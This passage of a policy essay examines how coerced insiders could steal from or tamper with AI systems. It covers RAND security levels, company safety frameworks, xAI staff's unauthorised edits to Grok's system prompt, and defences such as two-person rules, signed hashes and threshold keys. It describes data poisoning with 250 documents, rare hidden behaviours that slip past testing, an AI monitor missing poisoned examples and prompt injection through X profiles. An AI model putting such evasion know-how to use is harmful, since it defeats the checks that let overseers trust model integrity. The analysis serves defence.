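Suppose a foreign service threatens Dr Chen's brother. At a company with no compartments, she can hand over the recipe. From level 2 upwards she has only a summary, and at level 5 she can't name a colleague for the service to threaten next. Compartmentalisation limits the damage she can do and may make her a less attractive target, but it doesn't protect the people who wrote the recipe in these ways.

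RAND argues that an attacker needs more resources at level 5 as the number of compartments rises, because each one requires a separate operation. If a company had four compartments and an intelligence service had an independent one-in-five chance of coercing someone in each, its chance of succeeding in all four would be 1 in 625. But the attempts may not be independent, because a stolen personnel database could reveal the debts and foreign relatives of staff in every compartment. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards that were assumed to be independent. A company that compartmentalises its research should therefore protect its personnel files at least as well as the research.

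### Where a coerced insider fits

RAND puts insiders at level 3 with crime syndicates because strong protection against either takes a similar investment. It describes insiders as having much less money and expertise than a syndicate but significant access. That description fits a disgruntled engineer acting alone, but not one being threatened by a foreign intelligence service, because the service can add the resources of level 4 or 5 to the engineer's access.

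RAND's rules partly deal with this. Each level of attacker has all the abilities of the levels below, so a state at level 4 can also use an insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present the encrypted compartments of level 4 as the main defence against agents planted by a state. But they say that level 3 monitoring would also constrain an employee recruited by a foreign service. A company that claims level 3 could therefore mean that it can stop a lone thief, or that it can stop someone with a state's help.

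Money is also a poor measure of coercion. A state might spend less than $1,000, the budget of an amateur, to send two officers to see an engineer's mother in Chengdu. The visit is frightening because of the state's power over her, which an amateur could not buy.

Describing an insider's access and outside backing separately would be clearer. Ding and Cheon both had valuable access, but only Cheon said that a foreign state had threatened him. A cap on copying would work equally well against insiders with or without outside backing. Behavioural monitoring would probably work less well against those with backing, because an experienced intelligence service can advise them on how to avoid attention.

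The scheme also leaves out most of the danger to output integrity. Both RAND reports are about stolen secrets and discuss tampering only in passing. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a think-tank report on hidden changes to AI systems, argues that protection against such changes gets too little attention compared with secrecy. A reviewer who approves an unsafe model out of fear copies no files and visits no unusual part of the network, so the approval looks like normal work to a monitoring system.

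Strict compartments could make such pressure more effective. Someone coercing staff to leave a result out of a safety evaluation has to worry that one of its 30 readers will object, but if only three people can read it, frightening two of them may be enough. A company could reduce this risk by restricting access to the details of how a model works while letting more people see the test results and the reasons for a decision.

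### What the companies and the EU promise

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they will protect increasingly capable models. They revise these frameworks often, so a promise about insiders means little without its date.

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which insiders its security promises cover. Its Responsible Scaling Policy included a security standard called ASL-3, which it first applied to a model in May 2025. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insider risk. About a week before releasing that model, Anthropic narrowed basic insider risk to employees who had no access to systems that process model weights and could not request temporary access. It classed employees who had such access, or could request it, as sophisticated insiders and excluded them from the standard, along with insiders whom a state had compromised.

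The excluded group contains the people a foreign service would most want to threaten. Anthropic left out states that specifically targeted it on the grounds that testing should show the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This argument is reasonable if a state keeps stolen weights to itself, but weaker if the state passes them on.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to rely more on published goals and regular risk reports. One goal is to keep central records of important development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. These searches could expose a compromised employee sooner, but the goal does not commit Anthropic to having security that would withstand one.

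The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for layered defences, need-to-know access, monitoring and independent audits for models that reach "High" capability. It doesn't specify which insiders those controls should stop, so an outsider can't use it to judge whether an incident like the hidden recorder breaks a promise.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers directly to RAND's levels. The February 2025 version recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. A revision that September kept this approach. RAND's level 2 does not cover insider threats, so the recommendation for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon offers no assurance against a dishonest or frightened employee.

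The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and all three did. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Recommended measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights. A March 2025 draft had set RAND's level 3 as the minimum, but the final text left companies more room to define their own goals.

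| Document | Insiders covered | Insiders excluded or left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Staff who can neither use nor request access to systems that process weights | Staff who can; any insider compromised by a state |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | None specified | All left undefined |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | None at level 2; insiders acting alone at level 3; insiders in standard state operations at level 4 | Insiders in a state's top-priority operations |
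| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Insiders in general | Insiders with state backing, unless the company includes them |

Only Google DeepMind's level 4 recommendation clearly covers an insider under pressure from a state, and it applies only to models that could automate AI research. The company also presents its levels as advice for the whole industry, which is weaker than a commitment about its own staff. All four documents focus on protecting weights, so a company could keep every promise in the table even if its staff revealed its best algorithmic insights in conversation.

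### Objections to stricter security

The most common objection to strict security is that it slows research. AI researchers often combine ideas from several fields, which is difficult if they may belong to only one compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept this and call the level 5 rule particularly challenging. For example, the people who write Dr Chen's summary don't know exactly what she is working on, so they may leave out the detail she needs.

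RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a company's algorithms would become about eight times as efficient in two years, but only about five times as efficient if security rules slowed its progress by a fifth. That loss might be worth accepting if a rival would otherwise steal the full eightfold gain, but not if the rival would soon find the same techniques anyway.

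RAND replies that its levels are conditional. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would need to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker, and let the company decide whether the protection is worth the cost. They regard levels 1 and 2 as ordinary good practice. Level 3 is stricter, but they note that defence contractors and other regulated businesses already work in similar ways. They advise companies that may one day need levels 4 or 5 to start early on buildings and vetting, which can take years.

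The 2024 report offers a more practical answer for weights. Some of its experts wanted to cut access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that better software can ease the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. Nobody has a similar safeguard for ideas that researchers must understand to use.

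Leaving each company to decide which security measures are worthwhile has a weakness, because a company counts its own lost research time, but much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem. This applies especially to travel bans and on-site housing, which a company would hesitate to impose if its competitors did not.

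Strict rules could also drive people away. A researcher whom several companies want to hire may refuse to live on site or let an employer read their messages. If those who leave are mostly people with families abroad, the company loses experienced staff, much as it would under a nationality ban. Former employees also take what they know with them, which RAND lists as a way for insights to escape. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues record sharp disagreement over the harm to organisational culture, but they don't estimate how many people might resign.

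Surveillance may also make staff less willing to ask for help. Like American clearance holders, employees at level 4 could lose access to sensitive work by disclosing a relationship that exposes them to coercion. Under the clearance rules, a prompt report counts in the person's favour, but RAND's description of its disclosure rule includes no such assurance.

Some of the 2024 report's advice could make matters worse. For level 3, it suggests telling employees that the company may aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files, whether deliberate or careless. The warning might deter a thief, but it would give someone who has already handed over a document under threat more reason to stay silent, and the coercer could repeat it to them.

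At level 2, the same report says that reporting a missing device should be easy and blameless, so that the company can disable it quickly. Companies could make reporting a threat against an employee equally easy and blameless.

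## Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, 2025

In February and May 2025, the AI company xAI blamed unapproved edits for political distortions in the answers of its chatbot, Grok. Nobody has reported that threats led to either edit. But the incidents suggest how much one employee could change alone, and so what someone might gain by threatening that employee. Most promises that AI companies make about insiders concern theft, which neither edit involved.

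Both edits were to Grok's system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation with its AI product, usually without showing them to the user. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide* gives the example of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot released in 2023, whose instructions included keeping its answers short. Training a large model can take months and a lot of computing power, but a system prompt is ordinary text that someone with permission can edit in minutes. The new wording then shapes every answer the product gives.

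### The February and May edits

In February, days after xAI released Grok 3, users noticed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI and X, the social network where Grok replies to posts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking for confirmation, thinking it would help. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025).

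Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read Grok's prompt. This helped, since users could quote the exact sentence that was wrong, but xAI had not found the problem itself. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, so the company apparently had some form of review.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement quoted by Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. The company acknowledged that someone had "circumvented" its code review (Newsday, 2025).

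Grok began mentioning "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans, in replies about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?", Grok responded with comments about attacks on white farmers.

A New York Times reporter first documented the replies, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The replies continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and X appears to have deleted them afterwards. xAI published its explanation late the next day. It did not name the person responsible, say exactly what that person had changed or explain how the edit got past review, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's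 xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* pointed out. Some of Grok's replies included supposed details of its instructions, but chatbots often invent these.

If a foreign intelligence service had wanted the May edit, it might have needed leverage over only one person. Because Grok is a public product, the service could also have checked that the person had obeyed by asking Grok a question. An engineer could not have hidden a failure to make the change, whereas a committee member can sometimes hide how they voted.

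The May edit was easy to notice because it affected many unrelated answers. Golbeck thought whoever wrote it had made a mistake and that the topic came up far more often than they intended. The February edit affected a much narrower range of questions, and users found it by reading the prompt. Outsiders would have had much more trouble finding a narrow edit to a prompt they could not read.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

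After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It put the prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, that week.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes. xAI traced the behaviour to an update made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to code that feeds into the Grok account on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company blamed several instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

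Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, checked the history of xAI's published prompts and found that that sentence had never appeared there. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Willison recommended that the company's software publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use. Until then, readers could check the wording on GitHub but could not tell whether Grok was using it.

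xAI's monitoring promise also looks weak. The company said it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, hours after the update, and it suspended the account's replies only that evening. KEYT reported that the faulty code was active for 16 hours. It isn't clear whether the monitoring team was already at work. If it was, either it missed the problem overnight or nobody on duty had the authority to stop the replies.

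It is harder to tell whether xAI kept its promise about review. The company described the July change as an update and did not call it unauthorised, so it may have passed the new checks. Either it passed and the reviewers failed to foresee what the instructions would do, or an important change to Grok's behaviour could still reach the public without review. xAI did not say in its published explanation who approved the update.

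xAI did keep publishing prompts. A week after the July incident, it released the wording of two fixes, one of which told Grok not to base its opinions on Musk's stated beliefs. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that xAI was regularly publishing the prompts for several Grok products. Of the eight AI companies it compared, only Anthropic also published system prompts for its leading models, and those covered its website and mobile apps. xAI was therefore more open than most of its competitors, even though its public record had been incomplete when people most needed it.

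Better review of the company's own edits would not have prevented some of Grok's later problems. In August 2026, for example, users manipulated Grok's replies through text in their X profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer alleged that the company had fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, 2026). The allegation is unproven, but colleagues who believed it would have a reason not to report being pressured.

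### Changes beyond the system prompt

A published prompt, even an accurate one, covers only part of what determines a chatbot's answers. After xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained milder than before. In tests in April 2025, it no longer named them as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls, such as further training, but an ordinary model update might also explain the difference. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

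Training also affects how much damage a bad prompt can do. After the July incident, the programmer Ian Bicking argued in a comment quoted by Willison that a small edit could not have pushed other companies' models into such extreme statements. If he is right, careful training limits what someone who controls only the prompt can do. But it also gives the people who train the model more power over the product.

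To build a model, a company gathers an enormous amount of text, filters out what it doesn't want and trains the model on the rest. It then trains the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples, which teach it how to respond to users. Staff save copies of the model along the way, test the finished version and release it with a system prompt. One person could alter the product at any of these steps unless someone else has to approve the change.

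| Step | What one person might alter | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and filtering data | The documents used, or the rules for removing them | Second approval; storage that prevents later edits |
| Further training | The examples that shape the model's responses | Second approval; a record of who or what wrote each example |
| Saving copies of the model | The file that the next step uses | A signed fingerprint of each approved copy |
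| Testing | Which results reach the people deciding on release | Repeat tests by a separate team |
| Release | The version or system prompt that goes into use | Two approvals and an independent comparison with the approved version |
| Running the product | The prompt, or code that adds instructions to it | Repeated checks against the approved record |

A change made during training is much harder to see than an edited prompt. A reviewer can compare two versions of a prompt and read the difference. Training examples slightly adjust billions of numbers in a model, and nobody can read the new behaviour directly from those numbers. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers used just 250 harmful documents to give models of very different sizes a hidden behaviour. A company therefore can't assume that a larger model will be safer.

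Examples used for further training need particular protection. They mostly come from private sources, so tampering with them usually requires an insider. IAPS thinks companies probably check them less thoroughly than text from the internet because they expect attacks to come from outside. Inspecting the examples afterwards may not be enough. In one study, an AI system looking for harmful examples missed them even after researchers told it exactly how the tampering worked. Companies therefore need to control who can add or change data, as well as search it for harmful examples.

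IAPS considers a consistent political slant fairly easy to detect by testing the finished model, because evaluators can ask many questions on the same topic. The May edit to Grok was similarly conspicuous, although it did not change the model's training. Behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is much harder to find. If it affected one question in 10,000, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen questions would miss it about nine times out of ten. Evaluators would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Examining the model's internal workings can reveal some changes that question-and-answer tests miss, but the methods are still unreliable for the largest models.

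### Requiring a second person

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. For a system prompt, one person would write the change and another would approve it. The release software should reject any version that lacks the second approval, because someone determined to avoid review could otherwise bypass it. The same rule should cover any code that can add instructions to the prompt, since the July problem came through such code.

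The reviewer also needs to see what the change does. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to system prompts, especially when instructions conflict. A company could ask the old and new versions the same 1,000 everyday questions and show the reviewer the answers that differ. If the May edit had changed the answers to 5% of these questions, the reviewer would have seen about 50 answers that mentioned South Africa. To catch an edit like February's, the test would also need questions about the company, its owner and prominent politicians.

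Requiring two approvals for an edit could protect an employee under threat as well as the product. Suppose a foreign official orders an engineer to make a chatbot play down a government's abuses. The engineer could submit the edit, wait for a colleague to reject it and truthfully tell the official that it had failed. The official would then have to pressure the colleague too, which is harder if the company assigns reviewers at random and doesn't reveal their names. The engineer should still be able to warn the security office privately, in case a hurried reviewer lets the edit through.

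Undoing a bad change should be easier than making one. A single person on the monitoring team could have the power to restore the last approved prompt at any hour, but not to write a new one. Someone on duty with that power might have ended the July incident overnight.

### Signed records and tamper-evident logs

A company can detect changes to a file with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash. When staff approve a model, they can sign its hash with a secret digital key. The company can later compare the signed hash with that of the model answering users, which would reveal whether someone had swapped the approved model for another. IAPS recommends making this comparison regularly, ideally through hardware that ordinary software can't override.

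Hashes can protect training data in the same way. IAPS recommends keeping the data in storage where files can't be altered once written, and recalculating the hashes from time to time. The company should also record where and when it obtained each document, which model produced any AI-written examples and what every filter removed. Staff can test the filters by adding harmful samples that a working filter should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

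An ordinary log is less useful if the person who made a change can also delete the entry about it. A tamper-evident log can still be altered, but the alteration is very hard to hide because each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone rewrites entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. They could also rewrite entry 41 and everything after it, but the newest hash would then differ from any copy an outsider had already saved.

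None of these records can show whether an employee approved a change willingly or out of fear. If a threatened employee approves a harmful set of examples, the records would help investigators later find the examples and every model trained on them, but the company still needs a second person to judge the change itself.

Training creates another difficulty because the model changes constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare it with. A company could save a copy after every adjustment, but for a one-terabyte model adjusted 100,000 times, the copies would fill 100,000 terabytes. Auditors might instead repeat part of the training from the recorded data and check whether they get the same model. Training currently involves some randomness, so even an honest repeat can produce a slightly different result. IAPS calls for research on making training exactly repeatable.

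### Checks from outside the company

Executives can weaken all of these safeguards. IAPS warns that they may be able to override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the staff who review their decisions. Gizmodo suspected that Musk was behind the May edit to Grok but acknowledged that it had no proof. A rule that requires a colleague's approval works poorly if the person asking can fire that colleague, so someone with leverage over an executive might not need to coerce any other staff.

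An outside auditor could keep the signed hash of each approved model and prompt and regularly compare it with what the company is running. IAPS also proposes giving users proof of which model version and system prompt they are dealing with. Such a check could have revealed in July that the published prompt differed from the one in use, without anyone having to wait for strange answers. It would be less useful against a change made during training, because the altered model could become the approved version.

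In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Renée DiResta warns that publishing prompts could become "transparency theater". She also wants companies to keep audit trails of what their models produce and to disclose when they adjust a model by hand after a news event, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision. An audit trail of Grok's replies would have preserved the evidence that X appears to have deleted. Disclosure would make it harder for a company to present a deliberate decision as a technical fault, though disclosure depends on someone inside being willing to report the decision.

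Strict controls would slow development, and IAPS accepts that this discourages companies from adopting them. Some could also create new risks. Dividing data filtering among separate teams prevents any ordinary employee from understanding the whole process, but it gives more power to the few people who do. A company could start with the system prompt, where a second approval takes a few minutes and the reviewer can read every change.

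## Keys shared among several people: the internet root key and the Northern Bank robbery

Requiring a second person to approve an action, such as changing an AI product or opening a vault, works only if a coercer can't pressure both people. A threshold rule extends this idea by requiring any k of n named people, such as three of seven, to act together. The managers of the key that protects the internet's naming system have used such a rule since 2010 and have published an unusual amount about how it works and when it has failed. The Northern Bank in Belfast relied on two officials to hold the keys to its vault. In December 2004 a gang took both men's households hostage and stole £26.5 million.

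### The root key and the people around it

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for .org, .com and every other ending. Forged answers from the system could send people to false websites, so a system called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that computers can check.

The American company Verisign signs the root zone with a working key, and the root key signs the working keys. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, store the public information they need to check the root key's signatures. A thief who could use the root key could make a false working key look genuine, but would still have to deliver forged answers to the victims' computers.

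ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through its IANA team. The team keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), a presentation by the head of the team, explains that the design mainly guards against undetected access. The team can replace the key if it knows that someone has reached it.

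Several people have to cooperate before anyone can use the key.

| Role | Who | What they hold or do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Staff | Runs the ceremony and holds a guard key to the officers' deposit boxes |
| Internal witness | Staff | Accompanies the administrator into the ceremony and safe rooms |
| Safe controller | Staff | Opens a safe |
| Crypto Officer | Seven outside volunteers for each site | Holds the key to a deposit box containing smart cards that activate the device |
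| Recovery share holder | Seven outside volunteers | Keeps part of the secret that decrypts a backup |

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations not affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. Three of a site's seven officers must take part before the device can sign anything.

They do this at a key ceremony, which the team holds about four times a year. A safe controller opens the safe holding the deposit boxes. Each box needs two keys, the officer's own and the administrator's guard key, as IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* sets out. The officers take out their smart cards, and three officers insert theirs one at a time to activate the device. The device signs the working keys for the next three months, and staff return everything to numbered, tamper-evident bags.

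IANA publishes a script listing every step of the ceremony. It streams the event, posts the recording and the software, and lets anyone with a concern interrupt. Participants can depart from the script if they record and explain the exception. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer describes the job as both holding a key and observing, which includes checking seals and serial numbers.

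A threatened officer has little to give away. The officer's metal key works only in a guarded room, together with the administrator's key. Every smart card has the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its policy. To get a false working key signed, a coercer would also need staff to load it into the device and everyone watching to miss it.

The smart cards and the device are in the same building, however, and in an emergency the staff could force the deposit boxes open without the officers (Internet Society, 2015). Others would see from an officer's absence or the damage to a box that something unusual had happened, so the officers' role as witnesses is at least as important as their role as keyholders.

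### Forcing a signature and blocking one

Suppose each of the seven officers independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. The probability that three particular officers are compromised and the other four are not is 0.01³ × 0.99⁴. There are 35 ways to choose three people from seven, so the probability that exactly three are compromised is 35 times as large, or about 0.00336%. Adding the much smaller chances of four or more gives a probability of 0.0034%, or about one in 29,000, that at least three are compromised.

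A coercer who instead wanted to stop the ceremony would need five of the seven officers to be compromised, because any three uncompromised officers could carry it out. The chance that at least five are compromised is about one in 480 million.

If a threshold rule requires k of n keyholders to approve an action, someone needs k of them to force it and n − k + 1 to block it. Raising k therefore makes the action harder to force and easier to block.

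| Officers required | Chance of enough compromised officers to force a signature | Compromised officers needed to block | Chance of that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 in 15 | 7 | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 29,000 | 5 | 1 in 480 million |
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 4 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 480 million | 3 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 | 1 in 15 |

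An organisation should therefore base its threshold on which failure would do more harm. A company releasing an AI model can usually survive a week's delay, so it could require five approvals out of seven. The same company might let any one person on duty shut down a dangerous system, accepting the risk that a coerced employee will shut it down needlessly.

Ordinary absences also limit how high the threshold can go. If each officer has a 10% chance of missing a ceremony through illness or a cancelled flight, a three-of-seven rule fails about once in 5,700 ceremonies. A five-of-seven rule fails about once in 39, or roughly once a decade at four ceremonies a year.

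IANA does require five of seven shareholders to recover the secret that protects the backup of the root key. A simple version of such sharing uses a line. The secret is the point where the line crosses the vertical axis, and two people each hold a different point on the line. Their two points together fix the line and reveal the secret, but one point alone gives no clue to it. In the usual five-of-seven version, seven people each hold a point on a curve that takes five points to fix, and any four of them together learn nothing about the secret. The higher threshold makes sense because the holders keep their shares outside the guarded sites and should hardly ever need them. Any three holders could block a recovery, but that would do harm only if some other disaster had already destroyed the working copies.

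The original designers did a similar calculation. The Internet Society quotes their target as less than a one-in-a-million chance that conspirators could compromise the key, assuming that 5% of participants are dishonest. The officers alone would not meet this target, because the chance that at least three of seven are dishonest is about one in 270. But if the plot also needs an administrator, an internal witness and a safe controller, each with an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the figure falls to about one in two million. Most of the protection in this calculation comes from dividing the work among people with different jobs.

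All these figures depend on participants being compromised independently and at random. A foreign intelligence service that wants three officers will choose whom to threaten. Against such a service, the threshold is better understood as the number of people it must coerce without anyone reporting a threat.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic, 2020

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key ceremony in El Segundo, workers came to replace a lock and found that one of the safes wouldn't open. The team had to consider whether the lock had failed or the safe controller had forgotten the combination or entered it incorrectly. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe, while the organisers worried that the officers would have to fly home before it was open. The ceremony took place four days late.

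Nobody was threatened when the lock failed, but the incident shows a gap in the calculation. Seven honest officers can't hold a ceremony if the safe stays shut, so an organisation estimating how easily a coercer could block an action must count everyone the action depends on, including the person who knows a combination. IANA could have moved the ceremony to Culpeper, where it maintains "a complete replica facility" (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*).

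The pandemic was a more serious problem, because it kept officers in several countries at home at once. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that without new signatures, many users would be unable to reach websites and other services from July. Its board approved a ranked list of options on 16 April:

- hold the ceremony as planned, with at least three officers present
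- choose a date when the three officers living in the United States could attend
- hold a ceremony in Los Angeles with staff only
- stop signing the root zone

Each step down the list needed approval from someone more senior. The president of the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA could approve a move from the planned ceremony to the American one, ICANN's own president could authorise the staff-only version, and only the board could stop the signing.

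On 23 April, seven people met in El Segundo. Four officers had sent their deposit-box keys to four different members of ICANN's staff. The officers watched over a private video call and could interrupt, and an outside auditor oversaw the process. Staff signed enough working keys for nine months instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

Some people in the technical community disliked the plan. Myasoedov (2020) wrote on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. The objection was fair, because employees of one organisation in one metropolitan area now held four keys that had belonged to independent people in different places. Someone could have obtained all four by putting pressure on ICANN's management. The officers could still watch on video, but they couldn't inspect a seal or look behind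 equipment.

The longer signing period also increased a risk. Olaf Kolkman, one of the officers, told TechTarget that signing each quarter limits how long a compromised working key can do harm. ICANN reduced this risk by releasing the signatures to Verisign three months at a time, though it then had to guard the later ones itself.

Davies called the wide dispersal of roles "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from a threat like the pandemic. He also said the team had designed the sites to allow a ceremony without enough officers but had not clearly defined when it could hold one. Someone who can declare an emergency may therefore not need to threaten any officers. A company with a threshold rule should decide in advance what counts as an emergency, require people outside the usual chain of command to confirm it, and tell all the keyholders at once when anyone declares one.

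### Replacing the root key, 2026

If someone gained access to the root key, IANA could replace it, but a planned replacement takes years. IANA published the current key in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone that March, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

ICANN announced on 15 October that the switch to the new key had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN also said it had received reports of some affected systems and was assessing them. In July, it had said that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status already recognised the new key.

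Long preparation protects against mistakes and also makes it harder to force a false root key into use. Resolvers that update automatically trust a new root key only after it has been in the root zone for 30 days. If a coercer made officers and staff introduce a false one, engineers around the world would normally have a month to notice and object. The delay would not help if the coercer made them use the existing root key to sign a false working key, because resolvers would accept that signature immediately.

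IANA now plans to replace the key about every three years and to publish each successor roughly two years before using it. It could then switch to the successor early if someone compromised the current key. But the policy requires IANA to deliver a key to all its active sites before publishing it, so the spare is in the same buildings as the current key. Davies had warned in 2020 that a standby key should avoid "fate sharing" with the one in use. A thief who opened the safes might reach both. An organisation that keeps a spare key for emergencies should therefore store it elsewhere and give it to different people.

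### The Northern Bank robbery, 2004

At about 10 p.m. on Sunday 19 December 2004, three masked men arrived at the west Belfast home of a Northern Bank official. They held his family there and drove him to his supervisor's house in County Down. According to Pogatchnik's *A perfect crime*, two men posing as police had already got in by claiming that a relative had died in a car crash. They tied up the supervisor and took his wife away blindfolded in her own car.

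The gang told the supervisor that both families would die if he or his colleague refused to help or raised an alarm. The two men, who held the keys to the bank's vault, went to work as usual on Monday and that evening let the gang take the money away in a van. The gang held the supervisor's wife for more than 24 hours.

Police blamed the Provisional IRA, and Sinn Féin, the political party associated with it, denied the accusation. Prosecutors later alleged that the official whose family had been held in Belfast was the gang's inside man, and charged him with robbery and false imprisonment. He said he was a victim. Magill's *'No evidence' against final man accused of Northern Bank robbery* reports that prosecutors withdrew charges against two other men for lack of evidence.

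The official's trial began in September 2008. The prosecution's case relied heavily on the claim that he had arranged a late change to the staff rota so that he would be working on the day of the robbery. IrishCentral's *Northern Bank trial collapses* reports that prosecutors had to drop this claim. They offered no further evidence, and the court found him not guilty that October. He was the only person still facing trial for the robbery itself, so the case ended with nobody convicted of carrying it out.

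Investigators had reason to ask how the gang knew which two officials to target. But from outside, an official who helps robbers because they are holding his family looks much like one who helps for a share of the money. One of the two officials spent years under suspicion of helping to arrange the ordeal before a court cleared him.

A two-person rule assumes that one person will refuse if the other is acting under pressure. The gang undermined that assumption by making each family's safety depend on both men, so each had a reason to want the other to obey. If the supervisor had refused, he would have endangered his colleague's parents as well as his own wife.

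### When one event reaches both people

Under a two-person rule, if each person has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each person's 1% risk comes from an event that compromises both at once, such as both households being taken hostage, which has a 0.1% chance of happening. Each person also has a separate risk of 0.9%, so the chance that both are compromised separately is 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total chance of joint compromise is about 0.11%, or roughly one in 925. Each person's risk is still 1%, but joint compromise is about eleven times as likely as it would be if the risks were independent.

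The shared event, a common-cause failure, accounts for more than nine-tenths of the joint risk in this example. Halving the shared risk would therefore nearly halve the total, while halving the separate risks through better vetting would barely change it.

Adding people may not help much either. If the same 0.1% event could affect all seven officers at once, the chance of compromising at least three would rise from 0.0034% to about 0.10%, almost as high as the figure for the two bank officials. Requiring five or even all seven officers would leave the chance at about 0.10%, because the event would still affect everyone.

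The figure of one tenth is invented, and no gang is likely to hold seven households hostage in seven countries. But it is easier to imagine a single event reaching seven engineers who work in one building, report to one executive and appear in one personnel database. An organisation assessing its safeguards should count the separate operations a coercer would need to defeat them, which may be far fewer than the number of people involved.

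### Separate places, employers and governments

Taking several families hostage is harder when they live far apart. The Northern Bank gang sent at least five men to two houses that were close enough to drive between in an evening. Holding a third family would have taken more people and given neighbours another chance to notice. If one of the families had lived in another country, the gang would have needed a second gang there to coordinate with.

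When keyholders work for different employers, no single manager can order or dismiss all of them. IANA's rule against officers affiliated with ICANN or Verisign serves this purpose. An AI company could require that one of the people who approve copying its model weights be an outside auditor, who doesn't depend on the company's executives for promotion.

Neither measure is enough if one government can pressure all the keyholders. In 2020 the El Segundo officers lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the United States, according to Domain Incite, so most governments would have struggled to pressure three of them through the police or their families. The United States is the exception, because both sites are there, as well as ICANN's headquarters and Verisign.

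A company can spread this risk without excluding staff who have relatives abroad. If three of seven keyholders must approve an action, two of them could have parents in China, and Chinese intelligence would still be one approval short if it pressured both families. The company would have to know where keyholders' close relatives live, but it should ask only for the information it needs.

### Undisclosed rosters and delays

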